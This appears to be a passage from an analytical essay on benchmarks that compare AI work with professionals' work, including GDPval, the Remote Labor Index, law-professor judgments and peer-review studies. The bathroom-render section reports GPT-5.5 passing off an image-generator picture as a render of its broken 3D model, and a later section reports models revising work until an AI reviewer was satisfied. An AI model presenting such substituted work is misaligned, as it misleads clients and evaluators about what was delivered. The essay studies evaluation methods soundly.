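So the graders' agreement was between a third and two fifths of the way from chance to perfect. This fraction is also roughly the correlation between two verdicts on the same deliverable. Verdicts on different attempts at the same task are probably less correlated, so a ρ of 0.5 looks cautious.

Even the corrected figure may overstate how well graders agree, because it pools strong and weak models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a win rate of 12.5%. Two graders who each picked its work at random 12.5% of the time would agree in 78% of cases, because both would usually pick the human's work.

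Disagreement among experts does not have to be error. Two editors can want different things from the same article. But suppose that one deliverable in each pair really is better and that every disagreement is a mistake. If each grader is right with probability a, two graders agree a² + (1 − a)² of the time, and agreement of 70.8% implies that a is about 82%. Now take an AI that does better work than the professional on only 30% of tasks. It wins 82% of those comparisons and 18% of the others, so its win rate is

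0.30 × 0.82 + 0.70 × 0.18 = 37%

Random mistakes pull any win rate towards 50%, which people read as parity. With graders like these, a measured gap of five points corresponds to a true gap of nearly eight. More verdicts of the same quality would only make the estimate of the 37% more precise.

The blinding was also imperfect, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. They removed model names from the files but didn't change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Stray black squares were a more visible clue. They appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs until the researchers changed its instructions, so a grader who had seen a few of these files could recognise others.

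It is hard to say which way this biased the scores. The story experiments described earlier suggest that people mark down work they believe AI produced, which would make 47.6% an underestimate. But people who accept paid work from an AI company may like AI more than most of their profession does. Asking graders to guess the source after each verdict would help settle this.

Graders also judged appearance and substance together. Claude Opus 4.1, which did especially well on formatting and slide layout, scored higher overall than GPT-5, which did especially well on following instructions and calculating correctly. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, mostly for formatting faults, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Clients do care about layout, but an employer who mainly needs the numbers to be right can't tell from the overall score which model to choose.

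Because expert grading is expensive, OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% agreement between human graders. After the correction for chance, its agreement was only about two thirds to three quarters of the human level. It was also less reliable on OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output. OpenAI recommends using expert graders where possible. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects covered in the next section, uses human graders because automated ones failed on its projects.

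### Serious errors in winning and losing work

Every loss lowers a win rate by the same amount, whether the AI's report was slightly dull or recommended fraud. To separate these cases, the researchers had other experts rate how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were.

| Rating of GPT-5's losing deliverables | Share |
|---|---|
| Better than the human's after all | about 23% |
| Acceptable, but weaker than the human's | about 48% |
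| Bad and unfit for use | about 26% |
| Catastrophic | about 3% |

"Catastrophic" means harmful or dangerously wrong, such as insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending something that would cause physical injury. GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, so 3% of the losses is a little under 2% of all its deliverables.

The experts did not rate the winning deliverables or any of the professionals' work. Without ratings for the professionals, nobody can say whether 3% is high. Lawyers and nurses make dangerous mistakes too, and a fair comparison would count those the same way.

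The missing ratings for winning work matter even more. A grader who notices a wrong diagnosis will normally choose the other deliverable, so errors that graders catch end up among the losses. An error the grader misses doesn't hurt the AI's chances, and a polished document may win despite it. Undetected serious errors would therefore be among the winning deliverables, which are also the ones a client would use.

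This bears directly on the savings that the researchers estimate. On average, a professional's deliverable cost $361 and took 404 minutes, and an expert's review of an AI deliverable cost $86 and took 109 minutes. Suppose that an expert tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result, keeps it if it is better than a professional's and otherwise does the task from scratch. With a win rate of 39%, the expected cost is

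$86 + 0.61 × $361 = $306

plus less than a dollar for running the model. The saving is about $54 per task, and the work goes about 1.12 times as fast. That is far below the hundredfold gains in speed and cost that OpenAI's announcement mentions, which leave out human review, as the company says there.

Patwardhan and colleagues note that their estimates also omit the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The expert keeps 39% of the AI's deliverables. If one in a hundred of those contains a catastrophic error that a professional would have avoided, such errors affect 0.39% of all tasks. By a rough calculation, they would cancel the whole saving if they cost about $14,000 each on average, which is not a large sum in a hospital or a law firm.

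The researchers point out that some of their other assumptions understate the saving from using AI. They count the time spent reviewing the AI's work but not the time a manager would spend reviewing a professional's, and they assume that the professional's work is always usable. Newer models also win more often, which raises the saving. But the share of serious errors among accepted deliverables remains unknown, and 220 tasks are too few to show that it is small. Even if experts had checked one deliverable per task and found no catastrophic errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1.4%.

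### Which work the tasks represent

The 220 graded tasks cover 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks, or 14%. The 1,470 are evidently the tasks for the 44 occupations, since O*NET lists many thousands more. Coverage is higher for broader categories, with 25 of 35 skills and 26 of 41 types of work activity. So the benchmark includes most kinds of digital office work, but only a few tasks of each kind.

GDPval excludes physical tasks and those that depend on personal data, proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. Each remaining task can be assigned in a single message with everything needed attached. Graders described 89% of the requests as well specified.

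Professionals rarely receive such complete instructions. OpenAI's announcement acknowledges that a lawyer may have to talk to a client before deciding whether a brief is the right document to write. The benchmark also allows no second draft, so it cannot show how well an AI responds to a client's comments. Allowing only one draft may understate the AI's abilities as well as overstate them, since a short exchange might fix many of the losing deliverables.

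To test how much the detailed instructions mattered, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the 220 tasks, so the size of the drop can't be applied to the main results. It also doesn't show how a professional would have done with the same short requests. An outsider might also have struggled, while an employee of the firm would already know most of what was missing. Models have improved since GPT-5, but a high score on the full requests is still weak evidence of how well a model would handle short ones.

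In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT analysed 12,078 examples of 6,648 O*NET tasks, with over 60,000 ratings by people with relevant job experience. The examples come from a wider project that covers more than 10,000 O*NET tasks, according to the paper's preliminary version. Five of the study's 41 AI models answered each example, and a worker rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view it. A score of 7 or more means the answer is usable without edits.

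Averaged over all the models, including old and small ones, 60% of answers reached that level, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Legal work had the lowest share of usable answers, at 49.8%. The text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair jobs had the highest, at 69%. Among leading models, the success rate on tasks that take about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

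This design makes much better use of its ratings. Each model received nearly 1,500 on average, fewer than GDPval's 1,980, but they covered well over a thousand different examples rather than 220, so they are close to independent.

Each rating is less informative, however. The workers had no human deliverable to compare with, so they relied on their own idea of an "average worker". The models wrote at most 700 words and could not open files or use software. The researchers also selected the tasks by asking GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, where AI could save at least 10% of the time, which favours work that suits AI. Their 60% measures acceptance and GDPval's 47.6% measures preference, so the two figures cannot be compared directly.

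The studies also differ on how much success falls as tasks get longer. GDPval's win rates were highest for tasks under two hours and fell steadily with length. Mertens and colleagues found that a task ten times as long lowered the share of usable answers by only 6.6 percentage points. Their 700-word cap on answers may explain part of the difference, since few week-long tasks can be completed in so few words. But 84% of the answers were under 600 words, so the models seldom reached the cap.

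Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to representative sampling altogether. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they argue that tasks should not be chosen by share of GDP or from O*NET, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and deliberately omits government and real estate. This is reasonable for tracking the most capable models, but a property manager who wants to know whether an AI can handle leases would learn more from GDPval, even though only five of its graded tasks come from that occupation.

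## The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept the project?

In GDPval, about half of GPT-5's losing deliverables were still acceptable, so a lost comparison does not mean a client would have rejected the work. Judges for the Remote Labor Index (RLI) consider directly whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built this benchmark from jobs freelancers had already finished, mostly for paying clients.

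*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 freelance projects, such as animating a pair of earbuds, building a browser game and redesigning a bathroom. Each project consists of the client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and the freelancer's finished deliverable. The projects took freelancers an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of about 11.5 hours. The average price was $633, and the median was $200.

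The researchers bought most of these from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who chose which past work to sell and received an average of $41 per project. They started with 550 projects and removed those that were incomplete or could not be displayed in a web browser. They also kept only projects where the freelancer's own deliverable succeeded. The human success rate is therefore 100% by design, which no real group of freelancers would achieve.

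### Judges who knew which work was human

RLI is not a blind comparison. Judges see the freelancer's deliverable, labelled as the reference, next to the AI's, and choose one of three verdicts:

1. The AI's work does not satisfy the brief as well as the reference, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the reference, and a reasonable client would accept it.
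3. It meets the second standard and is better than the reference overall.

The automation rate is the share of projects that receive the second or third verdict from a majority of three judges. The verdicts combine whether a client would accept the work with how it compares to the freelancer's, and none covers work that is slightly weaker than the freelancer's but still good enough to buy. The judges also learn to overlook minor flaws in the AI's work that the freelancer's work shares, since the client accepted those.

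Knowing the source could make judges harsher, as it did in the story experiments. But telling judges the source also let the researchers train them to look for typical AI faults, such as nonsense text in images or a house that changes between views, which should make them better at detecting bad work. The label probably made little difference in 2025, when about 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupted or unusable files and 36% were incomplete, including a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Prejudice matters more now that more of the work is close to the standard.

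Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time. That sounds far better than the 70.8% for GDPval, but it is mostly a consequence of nearly every project failing. Two judges who ignored the work and each passed a random 2.9% of projects would agree in

0.971² + 0.029² = 94.4%

of cases. The real judges' agreement beyond chance depends on how often each of them passed a project, which the paper does not give. If each passed 5%, the correction used for GDPval's graders gives 0.41, and if each passed 3%, it gives only 0.04.

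A separate exercise is a better guide to how much judges agree, because they compared two AI deliverables and their verdicts were less lopsided. They agreed 56.9% of the time, while random choice among three answers would produce 33% agreement. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.36, about the same as for GDPval's graders.

The researchers also checked the verdicts. They reviewed every pass, and two of them re-judged 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no work that the judges had wrongly failed. With a sample that small, the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as 5.8%. Even that low an error rate would matter, because the best AI passed only 2.5% of projects. If judges had wrongly failed 5.8% of the rest, its true score would have been about 8%.

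### From 2.5% to 41.3% in a year

Manus, a commercial agent that carries out computer tasks, had the highest score in October 2025, at 2.5%. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 4.2%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added three models in July, and the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored about 16%.

The Center first published that figure as 16.1%, and Clark (2026) reported it on July 6 in *Import AI 464*. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the evaluators had covered only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 passed 35 of those 218, or 16.1%. If it had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 35 out of 240, or 14.6%, still the highest at the time. The Center said the missing projects were spread evenly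 across fields and levels of difficulty, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

The figure is now 15.8%, both in the Center's update and on the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Neither gives a reason for the change. Most likely, evaluators later finished evaluating the missing projects and Fable 5 passed three of them, since 38 out of 240 is 15.8%. Every other score on the leaderboard also corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240.

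The newest result is much higher. Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, citing Anthropic's published comparisons, that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, compared with about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Date | Model | Score | Projects passed, from the score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1–5% |
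| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 2–8% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 4–10% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5–13% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 12–21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35–48% |

The leaderboard gives no confidence intervals, but they are easy to calculate because each project counts once. The 240 projects provide about as much information as 240 independent judgments, so they don't need the adjustment that GDPval's repeated comparisons do. The intervals show that the rise over the year is far too large to be chance, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is only five projects and could easily be luck.

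The rise came from changes in the test setup as well as better models. In the first tests, agents worked in sessions of an hour by default and could spend at most $30 per project, though they spent only $2.34 on average. In July, each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a graphics processor when it needed one. A second AI agent also reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the reviewer approved it or the money ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. No published test has run an old model in the new setup, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the models and how much from the setup.

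A generous setup is reasonable for finding out what a model can do, but an employer also has to pay for the failures. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each accepted deliverable would have cost about $950, compared with the freelancers' average price of $633. Most projects stayed under the limit, so the real figure was lower, but someone would also have to check all 240 deliverables to find the 38 acceptable ones. The projects an AI passes may also be the cheaper ones. In 2025, Manus passed 2.5% of the projects, which made up only 1.2% of the total value.

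### Why the same model scored 74% and under 3%

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared RLI with GDPval for the research group Epoch AI. In February 2026, the top score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on RLI. Different models held the two records, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 alone showed a similar gap, scoring 71% on GDPval (74% in its more expensive Pro version) and at most 2.5% on RLI.

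Brand and Burnham don't divide the 70 points among the possible causes, but the published figures put rough limits on some of them.

The difference in what judges were asked explains little of the gap between the GDPval and RLI scores. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval includes ties, and RLI also gives credit for work that is only as good as the human's. Without ties, GPT-5.2 Pro would still have scored 60% on GDPval. RLI's judges also had to consider whether a client would accept the work, but many of the deliverables that lost on GDPval were acceptable, so judging only acceptability would probably have raised the GDPval score.

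The tools explain some of the gap, but probably not much. Brand and Burnham point out that, besides having a one-hour limit, the first RLI agents worked on Linux computers with little of the right software installed. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so the models had to use less capable substitutes. In another setup, models relied on a separate video generator that often garbled text. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 3.75% after the organisers had extended the time limit and installed more software. By July, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3% with even better tools. If better tools caused all of the improvement over GPT-5.2, they would explain about four points of the 70-point gap. Software that the models still lack could explain more, but nobody has measured its effect.

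The remaining difference is in the tasks. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, delivered as documents, spreadsheets or slides. RLI consists mostly of visual and audio work, such as 3D models, animation, architecture and music. It also excludes content writing and related categories, partly because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have added little information. Excluding them makes sense for tracking progress, but it makes the score lower than it would be for freelance work as a whole.

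RLI's projects also take about four times as long as GDPval's, which Brand and Burnham gave as one reason to expect low scores. In the July results, models passed long RLI projects at least as often as short ones, which suggests that length matters less than they thought, although GDPval's win rate fell as tasks got longer. The Center for AI Safety explains that current models can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, yet fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. The kind of work therefore seems to explain most of the gap between the benchmarks.

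Neither score is a good estimate for an employer whose work is a mixture. With GDPval's 74% and RLI's 4%, an office where 80% of the tasks resemble GDPval's and 20% resemble RLI's would expect

0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 4 = 60%

and a design studio with the opposite mix would expect 18%. Both figures come from the same generation of AI.

Like GDPval, RLI gives the AI a complete brief and no chance to ask questions or respond to feedback. It also excludes team projects, jobs that require talking to clients, and work whose quality takes time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham therefore expected that even very high scores on either benchmark would mean people delegating tasks to AI and checking the results, rather than AI replacing whole jobs.

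Scores have risen sharply since February. The third benchmark in their review, APEX-Agents, covers tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law. Its top score was 30% in February, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5% on a revised version. But the caution about whole jobs still has some support. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work.

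### The bathroom render

One RLI client wanted a bathroom redesign and furniture layouts for the rest of the apartment. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements. Among other things, the designer had to deliver three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic pictures and the 3D model used to make them.

Normally, a designer builds the room to scale in 3D software, which calculates what a camera would see from a chosen point and produces a picture called a render. If the bath is 10 centimetres too long for the wall, the model will show it, and if the client wants to see the room from the door, the designer can move the camera.

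GPT-5.5 delivered a misshapen 3D model with no surface materials. Its picture of the bathroom looked good, but it came from an image generator, which draws a plausible room from a description or a reference image instead of calculating the view from the 3D model. The fittings in the picture might not fit the real bathroom, and the client couldn't have used the 3D model to show the same room from another angle. Anyone who judged only the picture could have accepted it, and the only way to discover the substitution was to inspect the shapes in the 3D file.

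More judges are no protection against this kind of flaw unless they open the file. Suppose that 30% of judges do so and reject the work, while the rest look only at the picture and accept it. The chance that at least two of three judges reject it is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 22%

which is lower than the chance that a single judge would. With five judges, the chance that a majority reject it falls to 16%. Majority voting works well when most judges are right, but it discards the evidence when only a minority have looked in the right place. If one judge's objection were enough to send the work for a closer check, three judges would catch the problem 66% of the time. RLI's judges explain their verdicts in writing, so the organisers could use the objections in this way.

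Verdicts also depend on how long judges look. RLI's judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each one, and the researchers told them to stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. That was long enough in 2025, when many flaws were obvious. Good work takes longer to judge because the judge has to check all of it before accepting it. Mazeika and colleagues therefore expected judging times to rise and agreement to fall as AI work improved. For example, a ring that Fable 5 designed in July looked much better than earlier attempts, and only a closer look revealed that the prongs were crude and unprofessional.

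### An automated judge that passed too much

Human judging is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted its pass mark until its overall pass rate on four older models was about 3%, close to the human judges' 3.3%. They then used the same pass mark to judge two newer models.

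| Model | Human judges | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The match on the older models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the pass mark to produce it. A judge can also pass the right number of projects while choosing the wrong ones. For GPT-5.5, one of the newer models, the automated judge passed 43 of 240 projects (17.9%), but the human judges passed only 15. Even if all 15 were among the 43, the other 28 were not, so at least 65% of the automated passes were wrong by the human standard. For Opus 4.8, also a newer model, the share is at least 56%.

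The Center's explanation is that judging this work requires the same skills as doing it. A judge has to operate 3D or video software well enough to find the faults, and operating software was one of AI agents' weakest skills at the time. An agent that can't inspect a 3D model properly has to rely on a picture of it, and newer AI models had become much better at producing good pictures.

The second agent that reviewed the work in July may have increased the overestimate. The newer models revised their deliverables until an AI reviewer approved them, which removes only the faults an AI can detect. An automated judge that misses similar faults would then pass too many deliverables. The Center doesn't test this, but it could by running the same models without the reviewer and checking whether the overestimate shrinks.

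The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). A developer could use it to choose between two versions of a system. But an employer who used it to estimate how much of the work a client would accept would be badly wrong, and adjusting the pass mark again would fix the estimate only until the next models came out. Each adjustment requires people to judge the newest work, which is the expense the automated judge was meant to avoid.

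## Law professors, examiners and frequent AI users as judges

The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index passed too much work because it couldn't detect the flaws. People also miss flaws when they lack the knowledge or time to check the work properly. Judge sensitivity, meaning how reliably judges notice real flaws, therefore limits what a blind comparison can show.

### How missed flaws change the numbers

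Suppose an AI's reports are as good as a professional's, except that one in five contains a wrong figure. A judge who notices the wrong figure prefers the professional's report. In all other comparisons, the judge is equally likely to pick either one. If judges notice the wrong figure with probability s, the AI's win rate is

0.5 × (1 − 0.2s) = 0.5 − 0.1s

Judges who notice every wrong figure give the AI a win rate of 40%, ten points below an even split. Judges who notice half of them give it 45%. The visible difference shrinks in proportion to s. The number of judgments needed to detect a difference depends on the inverse square of its size, so it grows by 1/s². At the 5% level with 80% power, the numbers are:

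| Share of flaws judges notice (s) | AI's win rate | Judgments needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 155 |
| 50% | 45% | 619 |
| 25% | 47.5% | about 2,470 |
| 10% | 49% | about 15,500 |
| 0% | 50% | no number is enough |

If the aim is to show that the AI is as good as the professional, collecting more judgments can make a wrong result more likely. In a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin, the AI should fail if fully observant judges would choose it only 40% of the time. Judges who notice a quarter of the flaws would choose it 47.5% of the time, which is inside the margin. With these judges, the AI passes about a third of the time with 619 judgments and about 80% of the time with 2,470.

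If the tester knows that s is 25%, they can correct for this by dividing the margin by four, to 1.25 points, and the test then takes about 9,900 judgments. Without knowing s, they can't make that correction or tell how large a real difference the margin allows.

### Sixteen contracts professors

Legal questions often have no single right answer, so a study of legal work depends heavily on its judges. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (2026), Salinas, Frieders and colleagues recruited 16 professors from 14 US law schools who all taught contract law from the same casebook. Each professor submitted eight questions of the kind students ask after class. The researchers picked 40, ten each on cases and statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical disputes, and policy. In one hypothetical, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then cancels the offer when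 the swimmers are halfway there.

Each professor answered ten questions that other professors had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro (a general model) and NotebookLM (which could consult the casebook), answered all 40 questions. The professors then compared pairs of unlabeled answers to the same question and chose the one they would rather give a student. They could not call a tie.

The AI won 75.33% of its comparisons with the professors' answers. That figure is based on fewer than the total of 2,918 comparisons, because some were between two AI answers. All 16 judges favored the AI, each picking it at least 56% of the time. Each professor's answers won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the AI's, so the AI was about level with the best professors. Its lead was similar for all four kinds of question.

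The researchers asked the professors to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid doing research or thinking for long, so the answers were not their best work. They fairly represent what a professor might say in office hours, but they are weaker evidence of what a professor could write with an hour and access to a library.

Judges had the option of flagging any answer that they thought would harm a student's learning, but nobody marked the answers right or wrong. The flag rate averaged 3.53% for the AI and 12.06% for the professors, and was almost 40% for one professor. In the organizers' trials, a comparison took about 45 seconds. In that time, a contracts professor will probably notice a garbled version of a familiar rule, but can more easily miss a wrong detail from a case they don't teach.

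The flag rate is therefore roughly the true rate of harmful answers multiplied by s. If judges caught half of the harmful answers, the true rates would be about 7% for the AI and 24% for the professors. For the two true rates to be equal, the judges would have had to catch the professors' harmful answers 3.4 times as often as the AI's. Fluent writing can hide mistakes, but an effect that large seems unlikely, so the AI's answers were probably harmful less often. The researchers could check this more directly by comparing answers with the law on the 24 of 40 questions that the professors who wrote them labeled as having a clear answer.

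It is also unclear how far the judges shared a standard. Judges who picked Gemini's answer at random 76% of the time, its actual win rate, would agree with each other about 63% of the time. The professors agreed about 65% of the time on doctrine and hypotheticals, 68% on cases and statutes, and 77% on policy, so their agreement was well above chance only on policy. Salinas and colleagues find stronger evidence of a shared standard, but they compare these figures with the lowest agreement that the win rates allow. Random judges would often exceed that minimum too. Better evidence is that judges were more likely to choose a professor's answer if other judges had preferred it.

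Law professors disagree about ordinary student work as well. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, cites an exercise in which 17 professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades correlated at only 0.58 with the others'. Averaging more grades reduces this disagreement but can't correct a mistake that all the graders make.

### What 16 judges and 40 questions support

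Since all 16 judges favored the AI, we can be 95% confident that more than 83% of professors like them would. This may not hold for law professors in general, because only 16 of the 60 professors the researchers invited took part. Of those 16, 38% taught at one of the 14 top-ranked law schools, compared with 22% of all 60.

The 40 questions support the overall result quite well. Even if we count only one independent judgment per question, the 95% range for the AI's win rate is about 60% to 86%. But the questions are common ones from one first-year course, and the researchers avoided niche topics, where a model seems more likely to invent something. Forty questions are also too few to rule out rare errors. Even if the AI had answered all 40 perfectly, it could still make a serious error on up to 7% of such questions.

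The professors judged the answers in August 2025, and newer models are probably better. The researchers used Llama-4 Maverick, a Meta model, to judge nine more systems, after checking that it agreed with the majority of professors as often as the best-matching professor did. It ranked every AI system above the average professor, with Claude Opus 4.7 first. None of this measures whether students learn more from the AI's answers. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, Julian Nyarko, who led the research, says he and his colleagues are not recommending wholesale adoption of AI tutors.

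### Editors who had not read the manuscripts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), a Harvard study, reported an even more lopsided result with far fewer human judgments. The study used 124 research papers that academics had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to review drafts. The experts had written 134 reviews, and 65 of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same papers.

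The main judge was another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It compared each pair of reviews twice, with the order swapped, and a review won only if the model chose it both times. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), Claude's review won 132 of the 134 pairs, and GPT-5.5's choice changed with the order in the other two.

In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), only three people, all former journal editors, judged the reviews. Each judged ten pairs, and they picked the AI's review in 26 of 30 judgments. Turner reports that they didn't know an AI had written one review in each pair, which should have limited any prejudice against AI.

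If the 30 judgments are independent, the 95% range for the AI's win rate is 69% to 96%. All three editors must have favored the AI, because any two of them could account for at most 20 of its 26 wins, which leaves at least 6 out of 10 from the third. But three editors are weak evidence about editors in general. All three could favor the AI without it being surprising, even if only 40% of editors did.

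A more serious limitation is that the editors had not read the manuscripts. If a review complains that a study failed to control for income, an editor can tell whether the complaint is clear and would matter if true, but not whether it is true. The editors must therefore have caught almost no false claims, except those that were implausible in themselves. GPT-5.5 also made its main comparison from the reviews alone. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) notes that in a later check with the full manuscript, GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI's review in at least 132 pairs.

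King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. They counted 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of the AI's claims (5.5%) and 152 in 956 assessments of the human reviewers' claims (15.9%). This check provides evidence that the editors couldn't, and it supports their preference. But it catches only false statements, so it would not reveal that a reviewer had overlooked a paper's fatal flaw.

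Other comparisons of peer reviews have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite two. In one, at BMJ Open, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Carnegie Mellon researchers had scientists judge every criticism in a review separately, which took nearly ten minutes per criticism. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. This result was much closer than Harvard's, but GPT-5.2 is an older model than Claude Opus 4.8 and was compared with the best reviewer of each paper.

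### Do experts just reward length and polish?

Judges in these studies may have been responding to length and polish rather than substance, and there is some evidence for this. Of seven text features that Salinas and colleagues measured, only length clearly helped an answer win. They estimated that lengthening one of two evenly matched answers by one standard deviation would raise its chance of winning to about 65%. The researchers had used sample answers from the professors to set the AI's length limits, telling it to write 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 if necessary. But a quarter of those samples were shorter than 50 words.

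In an earlier study, *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), practicing lawyers and law students also generally preferred the wordier of two versions of a legal document. But they rated the brief version higher when they believed that a person had written it and AI had written the wordy one.

Length and style don't fully explain why the AI's work won. Its answers to the contracts questions won more often than the seven features predicted. Turner reports that the Harvard AI reviews kept their lead when the researchers compared only reviews of similar length, and when they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style.

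One reply to the objection is that real clients also like length and polish, so a test that removed the influence of those qualities would predict client behavior badly. This is partly right. If a student understands the longer answer better, it is a better answer for that student, and a well-designed report is worth more than an ugly one with the same content.

But clients also treat polish as a sign of care in the parts they can't check. That was reasonable when polishing took effort, because someone who was careful with the layout had often been careful with the figures too. An AI can polish a wrong answer as easily as a right one. A client who learns that a figure in a report is wrong will still like the layout, but may no longer want the report. So it makes sense to count style in the preference score and measure serious errors separately, with judges who have the time and knowledge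 to find them.

### Who can spot AI writing

In 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading in England submitted exam answers written by GPT-4 under the names of invented students. The examiners, who had no warning, missed nearly all of the AI answers. Current models write better than GPT-4, but examiners have also had more practice at reading AI prose.

The lack of warning probably mattered. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on how well people recognize AI-made text, images and voices. In one, people who knew their conversation partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who didn't know.

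In 2025, Jenna Russell and colleagues asked people who often used AI for their own writing to judge whether people or AI had written a set of articles. When five of these users voted on each article, the majority was almost never wrong.

Majority voting removes a much larger share of errors when the judges are good than when they are mediocre. If five independent judges are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99% of the time. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 68% of the time. Real judges are not fully independent, since several may rely on the same giveaway phrases. Those phrases also change with each generation of models, so frequent users may need to keep learning new ones.

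The professional judges in the review by Ramos vary enormously:

| Judges | What they judged | Share correct | Number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| University teachers of English as a second language | Translations into Arabic | 28% | 20 |
| Trainee teachers | School essays | 49.9% | 60 |
| Oral and facial surgeons | Research manuscripts | 54% | 20 |
| Medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | 56% | 17 |
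| Security professionals | Phishing content | 57% | 21 |
| University lecturers | Thesis excerpts | 57% of AI texts, 64% of human texts | 63 |
| Physical therapy admissions raters | Personal statements | 97% and 99% | 2 |
| Poets | Poetry | 100% | 2 |

The language teachers did much worse than guessing (a negative d′), so they noticed a difference between the AI and human work but mistook which was which. A majority vote would have made their result even worse.

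The two admissions readers' scores of 56% and about 98% are for similar documents, so the subject alone doesn't determine how well people do. The raters, the AI model and its instructions all differed, so the studies can't separate their effects. The highest scores also come from studies with only two judges.

Ramos concludes that people in general do not reliably beat chance, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Of 34 accuracy estimates, eight were clearly above 50% and one was clearly below. Most of the other 25 come from small groups. For the 17 medical school readers, for example, the 95% range is about 34% to 76%, which is consistent with guessing but also with being right three times in four. The ranges are cautious because they count each reader once, however many items that person judged, but they do not show that most professionals were guessing.

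Recognizing AI work is a different skill from recognizing bad work. In several studies that Ramos reviews, evaluators mistook AI-written documents for human ones and also rated them as better. An experienced lawyer can find a missing clause without knowing whether AI wrote the contract, and an experienced AI user can spot a chatbot's phrasing without knowing any contract law.

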